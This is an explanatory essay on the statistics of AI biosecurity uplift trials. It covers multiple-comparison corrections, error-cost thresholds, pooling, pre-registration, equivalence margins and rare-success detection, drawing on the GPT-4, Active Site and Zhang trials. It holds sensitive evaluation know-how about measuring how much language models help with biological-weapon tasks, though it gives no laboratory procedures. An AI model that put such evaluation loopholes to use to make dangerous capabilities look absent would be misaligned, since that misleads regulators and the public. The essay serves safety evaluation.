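In the *Bulletin*, Walsh described the dispute without taking a side. He wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, which is broader than the footnote's concession about total accuracy. He also noticed a problem with the scoring. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early error could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. That probably made the scores noisier and any real benefit harder to detect, even before the correction. (He also described the trial as using a single threat scenario, whereas the company states that each task involved a different biological agent.)

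Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on what the trial was meant to decide. If someone wants to know which stages GPT-4 helps with, perhaps to decide where to add safeguards, then the trial is testing many hypotheses and needs some protection against false positives. Without it, a chance result for one stage could easily have been reported as a main finding.

But the company's stated aim was a "tripwire" that would signal the need for caution and further testing. For that purpose, Marcus is mostly right. The natural test is one comparison of total accuracy in each group, with at most a mild correction for having two groups. The company's write-up doesn't mention committing to this test in advance, so the footnote's result is only suggestive, though that should still be enough to justify another trial.

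The company drew a similar conclusion, writing that GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information about biological threats and calling for more research. Some readers drew a much stronger conclusion from the trial. A forum post summarising it was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on the viability of bioterrorism attacks, and its author later added a note about Marcus's objection.

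### Which mistake is worse?

Scientists usually treat false positives as more serious than false negatives, because a false discovery can mislead a whole field. *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies* points out that anyone who corrects for multiple comparisons implicitly makes this judgement, and proposes choosing significance thresholds according to how serious each kind of error is.

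In safety work, by contrast, missing a danger may be worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm might lead a company to spend some months on testing or add an unnecessary safeguard, while a missed danger might contribute to an attack. OpenAI made this point about its own statistics, and Vaccaro and colleagues want corrections in uplift trials to be lenient for the same reason. The FDA, which regulates drugs in the United States, similarly tells companies in its guidance on trial statistics that false negatives are usually the greater concern when they test for side effects. It still considers corrections appropriate in those tests.

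Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, defend a strict threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse the same data. For a single outcome, this is as strict as Bonferroni with ten tests. They also want trials large enough to detect effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which takes roughly 170 to 300 people per arm for 80% power at that threshold. The threshold is workable in a trial of that size, but a trial with 25 people per arm would miss many large effects.

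A simple calculation shows how the best threshold depends on costs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model raises scores by 0.8 standard deviations and a 90% chance that it does nothing. A trial has 25 people per arm and one outcome, with a one-sided test at threshold α. The expected cost is

0.9 × α × (cost of a false alarm) + 0.1 × (1 − power) × (cost of a missed danger).

The table gives the threshold that makes this as small as possible.

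| Cost of a missed danger, compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.5% | 60% |
| Equal | 1.4% | 74% |
| 10 times | 8% | 93% |
| 100 times | 29% | 99% |

In this example, a threshold of 0.5% is best only if a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed danger. Few people would accept that weighting for biological weapons. But the best threshold also depends on the 10% rate of real effects, which is an invented figure. If real effects were much rarer, a stricter threshold would be better.

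False alarms can also do more harm than this suggests. A threshold of 29% would flag nearly three in ten harmless models. Companies might start to ignore the alarms, and unnecessary safeguards would make models less useful to ordinary biologists. A false alarm matters less if it only leads to a larger trial than if it stops a release. A company could therefore use a lenient threshold to decide whether to investigate and a stricter one to announce that its model is dangerous.

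It is better to choose such a threshold openly than to get one by accident. Ten uncorrected tests at the 5% level also raise the false-alarm rate, to as much as 40%. But the researchers may not realise this, and the rate changes whenever they add an outcome. One well-chosen test at the 20% level would produce fewer false alarms and might well detect more real effects.

### One outcome, or several combined

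Researchers can avoid much of the problem by naming a single primary endpoint. According to *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), a guideline from Australia's drug regulator, the TGA, no correction is needed if researchers define the primary outcome in advance and treat the others as supporting evidence. Hong and colleagues did not adjust their secondary outcomes, arguing that each measured a distinct skill. But their trial shows the weakness of relying on one endpoint, since only nine people reached it.

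The FDA's draft guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2017) describes how companies sort outcomes into primary, secondary and exploratory groups before a trial. One method it lists is to test outcomes in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first that isn't significant. An uplift trial might test total accuracy first, then completeness, then each stage of the task. The order matters because one unlucky result near the top rules out any claim about the outcomes below it.

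Researchers can also combine the outcomes into one score. Averaging over several tasks reduces random error, which makes small gains spread over many tasks easier to detect. The table compares a test of the average with five separate Bonferroni-corrected tests. It assumes 25 people per arm, two-sided tests at an overall 5% level, and a correlation of 0.3 between a person's scores on any two tasks.

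| True effect of AI | Chance that the average is significant | Chance that at least one separate test is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations on all five tasks | 76% | 58% |
| 1 standard deviation on one task, none on the others | 19% | 83% |

A test of the average is better at detecting small improvements across all outcomes, but much worse at detecting a large improvement in just one. This is a problem for uplift trials because someone making a weapon has to complete every stage, so help with the hardest stage could matter more than slight improvements on all of them. If experts can identify the main obstacle in advance, researchers could name two primary outcomes, the average and that stage, and test each at the 2.5% significance level.

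### Pooling instead of correcting

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) argues that the problem can disappear if researchers analyse all the outcomes in one multilevel model. Hong and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their five tasks. Such models move the estimates for different outcomes towards each other (partial pooling), whereas Bonferroni leaves each estimate unchanged and widens its confidence interval.

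Suppose AI appears to raise scores on five tasks by 1.4, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 points, each with a standard error of 0.5. The average is 0.8. If the true gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, the model keeps only part of each estimate's distance from the average:

0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.26

The largest estimate falls from 1.4 to about 0.96, and the smallest rises from 0.2 to about 0.64, because under the model, most of the spread is due to chance. With a Bonferroni correction, the largest estimate would stay at 1.4, but its interval would widen from about 0.4–2.4 to 0.1–2.7.

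Partial pooling makes good use of small samples, and Greenland and Hofman also recommend it. However, the model has to estimate how much the true gains vary, which is difficult with only five tasks. If AI really is unusually helpful at just one stage, pooling can also hide this by pulling that stage's estimate towards the others. In a safety trial, researchers should probably publish the unpooled estimates alongside the pooled ones.

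### Committing to a plan

These methods lose much of their value if researchers choose between them after seeing the results. Researchers can guard against this with pre-registration, which means filing a trial's outcomes and planned analysis with a registry beforehand. *STREAM (ChemBio)* directs uplift researchers to registries that economists and psychologists use. Researchers can still change the plan for good reasons, as Hong and colleagues did before unblinding.

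In uplift trials, pre-registration can protect against understated findings as well as the exaggerated ones it is usually meant to prevent. A researcher may want a striking result, while a company testing its own product may prefer a reassuring one. Walsh warns that company funding will create a perceived conflict of interest. OpenAI disclosed the awkward result itself, and there is no sign that it chose its correction to hide anything, but a registered plan would have shown that the choice didn't depend on the data.

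Researchers can also produce a misleading null result by publishing selectively. Suppose a model has a large effect and a company runs three trials, each with 81% power. There is a 47% chance that at least one finds no significant effect, and the company could publish only that one. A registry makes this harder because outsiders can see that the other two trials took place. It would also provide a record of trials that are never published, such as the three that Paskov and colleagues heard about.

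Security is an obstacle to public registration because a detailed plan might describe dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure registry, with restricted access and an independent review of the methods before data collection begins. They also want researchers to publish both raw and corrected p-values. If the GPT-4 trial had reported its p-value for total accuracy in each group and the number of tests in the correction, readers could have judged Marcus's objection for themselves.

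## What can a null or modest result show about risk?

A null result can show that an AI model's effect on one task is unlikely to be larger than the upper limit of the confidence interval, but it doesn't show that the model adds no risk. Suppose 1 of 20 people succeeds in each arm of a small trial, and 100 of 2,000 succeed in each arm of a large one. Neither trial finds a difference, but the interval extends to a gain of 19 percentage points in the small trial and only about 1.4 in the large one.

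In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of the interval for the core tasks was a gain of 6.9 points. That is reassuring if only gains of 10 points or more would be worrying, but of little use if a gain of 3 would be.

### Testing whether an effect is small

In an ordinary significance test, researchers start by assuming that AI has no effect, and they need strong data to reject that assumption. A small or careless trial usually fails to reject it, so bad research tends to look reassuring. In an equivalence test, researchers instead start by assuming that the effect is at least as large as some margin, and a trial that is too small fails to reject that assumption.

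A full equivalence test has one margin above zero and one below, with a one-sided test against each. For safety only the upper margin matters, since nobody needs protection from a chatbot that makes attackers worse at their work. (Statisticians usually call the one-margin version a non-inferiority test.) Researchers calculate

z = (margin − observed difference) ÷ standard error

and can rule out an effect as large as the margin, at the 5% level, if z is at least 1.645.

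The Active Site trial had an observed difference of −1.4 points and a standard error of 3.8. With a margin of 10 points, z is 3.0 and the trial passes easily. With a margin of 2 points, z is 0.9 and it fails. With a margin of 5 points, z is 1.68 and it narrowly passes, but it narrowly fails under the interval method that Hong and colleagues used, which suits rare outcomes better. They designed the trial to look for an improvement, not to show equivalence. Someone choosing a margin now could pick 6 points and report that the LLMs had passed, so researchers have to fix both the margin and the method before they see the data.

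Smaller margins require more participants. The table gives the number needed for a 90% chance of passing, assuming that 5% of people succeed in each arm.

| Margin | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 80 |
| 5 points | about 325 |
| 2 points | about 2,030 |
| 1 point | about 8,140 |

The required sample size is even larger if AI has a small real benefit. If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 7%, for example, showing that the gain is below 5 points takes about 1,070 people per arm, because the true gain is only 3 points below that margin.

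### Who should set the margin?

The margin expresses how much added danger people are willing to accept, so researchers can't derive it from statistics alone. They also have a reason to choose one that their sample is large enough to test, while a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose a wide one. A government body or an independent panel of biosecurity experts seems better placed to set the margin, if it publishes its reasoning before the trial begins.

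Kelly and colleagues want researchers to set a threshold for practical importance in advance, based on the task, the usual success rate and the scale on which people will use the AI. They warn against borrowing general conventions about what counts as a small or large effect. They also recommend considering an equivalence test when researchers expect little or no effect.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an invented example of good practice, in which a company tells the British and American AI institutes beforehand which results would move its model into a higher risk tier. The company lists five conditions, one of which is that novices gain at least 30 percentage points. Committing in advance is a good idea, but 30 points is a poor threshold for a hard task. If 5% of controls succeed, a model could raise the rate to 34%, almost seven times as high, without meeting that condition. Even a larger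 gain would not be enough on its own, because the company requires three of the five conditions.

### When nobody succeeds

Suppose none of the 77 people with LLMs had finished the core tasks. If each person has a chance p of success, the probability that all 77 fail is (1 − p)⁷⁷. This falls to 5% when p is 3.8%, so the data would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If none of n people succeed, the upper 95% limit on the success rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same limit applies to uplift, even without a control arm, because uplift can't exceed the success rate with AI.

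In Anthropic's 2026 scenario trial, none of the ten participants wrote a plan that met the company's standard for concern. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 26%, so as many as a quarter of similar biologists might have written such a plan with the same model. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 participants with none writing such a plan, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

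### Rare successes

A success rate below 4% is not negligible when the act is catastrophic. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at some very hard task from 0.1% to 0.2%. Detecting that increase with 90% power takes about 25,700 people per arm, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. In a trial the size of Active Site's, there would be a 79% chance that nobody in either arm succeeded.

Yet the model has doubled the expected number of successes, from 10 to 20 in 10,000 attempts. Even with only 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10% to 18%.

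No uplift trial can directly measure an LLM's effect on a task so hard that almost nobody succeeds. Researchers have to use an easier task, where success is common enough to count, and then judge what the result implies for the harder one. If skill follows a bell curve and an LLM raises everyone's skill by the same amount, the ratio of success rates with and without the LLM grows as the task gets harder. But if the hard task includes a step the LLM can't help with, the ratio may shrink to one.

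An average can also hide large gains by a few people. Suppose 6% of novices would succeed without AI. With a chatbot, wrong advice lowers the success rate to 5% for 98 of every 100 people, but the other two use the chatbot so well that their chance rises to 60%. The overall rate is then 6.1%, so a trial of any affordable size would find no effect, even though the chatbot made two in every 100 people ten times as likely to succeed.

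### What the best participants can reveal

One response is to look at the best performers instead of the average. If a novice with AI completes a task that people thought required years of training, that shows a novice can do it, and no p-value is needed. But the success may have little to do with AI. Five people in the Active Site trial finished the core tasks without it, and the top-scoring team in RAND's 2024 study seems to have owed its biology score mainly to careful reading.

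The best person in a small sample is also not very exceptional. A group of 77 has a 54% chance of including someone from the most able 1% of the population, and a 7% chance of including someone from the top 0.1%. For a group of ten, the chances are about 10% and 1%. Zhang and colleagues usefully chart the average score for the top half of each group as well as for everyone, but the top-half average describes fairly good users rather than the most able one in a thousand.

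If the arms differ in size, their best scores aren't comparable. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 people scores on average a third of a standard deviation higher than the best of 10, even if AI has no effect. Researchers could learn more about exceptional users by deliberately recruiting, for instance, people who already get unusually good results from chatbots, and randomising within that group. They would still need other data to estimate how common such people are.

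### From the trial to the real risk

Even a precise estimate applies only to the volunteers and tasks tested. Estimating the risk that a model adds in the world takes five further steps. The table shows whether I think the Active Site trial overestimates or underestimates how many people could do the work and, separately, how much AI contributes.

| Step | Number who could succeed | What AI adds |
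|---|---|---|
| Proxy task to real task | Overstated | Unknown |
| Volunteers to motivated actors | Probably understated | Unknown |
| Weeks to months | Understated | Unknown |
| Tested models to current models | Understated | Understated, unless safeguards hold |
| One pathway to all pathways | Understated | Probably understated |

The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the cloning task, and never required anyone to join the steps into one project. Success in the trial was therefore easier than success in reality, so Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have done the whole thing. The trial could overstate or understate the real uplift, depending on how much LLMs help with the missing parts, which it did not test.

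Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and they could not study at home. A determined person would read at night, look for human help and spend longer learning to use the chatbot. This would raise the success rate both with and without AI, so the gap between the two might grow or shrink. A real attacker might also be less capable than a Boston undergraduate and would have to work in secret. As *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to assume which traits matter most.

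*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that people overestimate how long it takes to learn basic laboratory skills. By its estimate, manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, learning to carry out a whole protocol takes weeks to months, and only expert judgement, such as diagnosing an undocumented failure, takes years. If these estimates are right, the trial's 156 hours ended while many participants were still learning.

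Their evidence includes the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly genetic-engineering competition. Most of those people had teachers, so they aren't a good guide to how fast someone learns alone. The Active Site controls had no teachers, and while more than half managed cell culture, fewer than a fifth managed cloning. More time would surely have helped some of the rest. The extra time might have reduced the measured uplift if LLMs mostly speed up learning that would have happened anyway, or increased it if they get people past obstacles that practice alone doesn't remove.

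Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems have also cut errors in the kind of analysis that went wrong in the cloning task. Safeguards would reduce the help users get compared with the trial, whose models had no safety classifiers. If the decision is about releasing one new model, only its advantage over models already available counts.

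A trial has to fix one route to misuse, while attackers can choose theirs. Suppose AI helps greatly with one of five routes and not at all with the others. A trial that tests a route picked at random has an 80% chance of missing the one where AI helps, but attackers would eventually move to it. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes another route for which evidence is lacking, in which a novice uses AI for the design and leaves the physical work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. The novice would then avoid most of the difficulties that Active Site observed, provided that someone agreed to do the work.

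A trial also holds the number of attempts fixed. Outside a trial, people who believe a chatbot will help them may attempt something they otherwise wouldn't, even if the belief is wrong.

These errors don't cancel in any known proportion, so nobody can turn a trial's result into a risk estimate by applying a correction factor.

### Why two trials reached opposite headlines

In February 2026, two research groups published trials of models from largely the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. One reported no significant benefit, and the other reported that novices became 4.16 times more accurate.

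| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Laboratory work towards a stated goal | Expert-written questions and coding problems |
| Outcome | Completing three tasks within eight weeks | Score on one question or problem |
| People | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, of whom 10 did all the written tasks |
| Comparison | Between people | Within people for the written tasks |
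| Effect measure | Risk ratio of 0.79 | Odds ratio of 4.16 |

The difference in effect measures explains only a little of the gap. As an odds ratio, the laboratory result is 0.78, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 3.0, which slightly overlaps the other trial's interval, starting at 2.63. But a test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance is not a good explanation, though the other trial's interval may be too narrow because it is based on so few people. If LLMs had multiplied the laboratory controls' odds of success by 4.16, about 17 people with LLMs would have finished instead of four.

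The studies differ more in how they measure outcomes. A correct answer to a written question earns credit by itself, but an equally good answer in the laboratory counted only if the participant recognised it, carried it out by hand and then succeeded at everything else. LLMs could therefore have helped with many individual decisions without changing which participants finished.

LLMs probably help with thinking more than with manual work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* interprets the two trials this way, and *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because much of the failure in the cloning task happened at the planning stage, on a computer, where the models gave bad advice.

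Who worded the questions may matter as much. Participants in the written trial could pass an expert's question on to a chatbot, while those in the laboratory had only a goal and had to write their own questions, and the mid-2025 models performed poorly when questions were badly worded. Some of the written trial's participants may also have been better at prompting, since they were what Zhang and colleagues call expert red teamers, people who test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave.

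Because the trials differ in all these ways at once, their results can't show which difference was decisive. Researchers could find out by giving the same novices the laboratory task in several forms, some with only a goal and others with an expert's written questions to ask the LLM.

### How far should a null change anyone's mind?

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the Active Site trial, thinks its result is good evidence that risk is lower than benchmarks had suggested. The result surprised most experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates somewhat. It also settled part of an old argument about how much novices can do unaided, which will make any future gain easier to interpret.

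The trial's null result is much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that LLMs would have no effect or that they would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, as the median forecasts implied. The chance of a null result is about 95% in the first case and 23% in the second, so learning only that the result was null should lower the probability of the large effect from 50% to about 20%. If the alternative had instead been a rise from 4% to 9%, which the trial had roughly 35% power to detect, the probability would fall only to about 41%.

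Righetti cautions that the trial tested one threat directly, that participants may not have drawn out everything the models could do, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. Policymakers should therefore weigh trials alongside other evidence. In a footnote, Righetti adds that the result is also informative about many other threats, because models' benchmark scores tend to rise together across subjects. That inference seems weak, since the two 2026 trials found very different uplift from largely the same models.

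The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. They evidently expected much of the gain seen in the laboratory not to carry over to the real world. These are opinions, and the doubling isn't an estimate of what uplift alone would cause, because a fivefold result would also be a sign that AI had advanced in other ways. The forecasts moved closer together after the respondents saw the trial's results, but they also saw one another's forecasts, which could have had the same effect.

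Critics of novice trials take a second position, that a null result among novices reveals almost nothing about the experts and partly trained people who matter most. Hong and colleagues themselves say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The objection is a strong argument against using the null result to declare a model safe, but a weaker one against using it to lower a risk estimate that had assumed large numbers of capable novices, and much of the earlier concern was about such novices.

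Others regard the null result as already out of date because models have improved, and Hong and colleagues say that policy can't rest on one fixed assessment. A null result goes out of date quickly because it covers only models no better than the ones tested. The controls' success rate will probably stay useful for years, and a finding of large uplift would also last, because later models are unlikely to be less capable. A company that cites an old null result for a new model has to show that the new model is no more capable than the ones tested, or run another trial.

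### What a report has to disclose

Readers can interpret a null result only if they know how large an effect the trial could have detected. In their guidelines for AI trials, Kelly and colleagues write that, without information about power and precision, a non-significant result doesn't imply that there is no effect. They want researchers to report the effect in its original units with a confidence interval and an exact p-value, along with the minimum detectable effect and the threshold for practical importance that the researchers chose beforehand. They also want the abstract to state whether the trial tested for a benefit, tested for equivalence or was exploratory.

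The strict significance threshold of 0.005 makes null results more common in a test for uplift, which could make dangerous models look safer. In an equivalence test, the same threshold makes a claim of safety harder to support. A report should therefore state which kind of test the threshold applies to.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* grades how well companies report their tests, not how good the tests are. Its first version was written for benchmarks, and only an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift trials, but several of its 28 criteria also apply to these trials. A company should state whether its test could rule a dangerous capability in, rule it out, or do either, which scores would count, and when it chose them. It should also describe what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating, and whether it had registered this publicly or with a credible third party. A company that ran a trial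 with ten people and no control arm would often have to report that no null result could have ruled the capability out.

Readers also need to know which participants and conditions a null result covers. The appendix calls for reporting the recruitment method, the participants' backgrounds and AI experience, the models and their safeguards, any training, and the steps researchers took against cheating. Kelly and colleagues add that researchers should report how much people actually used the AI and name the settings to which the result should not be extended. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the model offered little help or participants hardly used it.

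STREAM's request for predictions is particularly useful because null results go out of date. It asks companies how performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use the model, or over 12 to 24 months if anyone can download it. It also asks how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what they meant.

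Some details of a biology trial are too dangerous to publish. STREAM proposes that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This protects the details of the task, but it does not justify withholding the number of participants, the confidence interval or the margin, which would not help an attacker.
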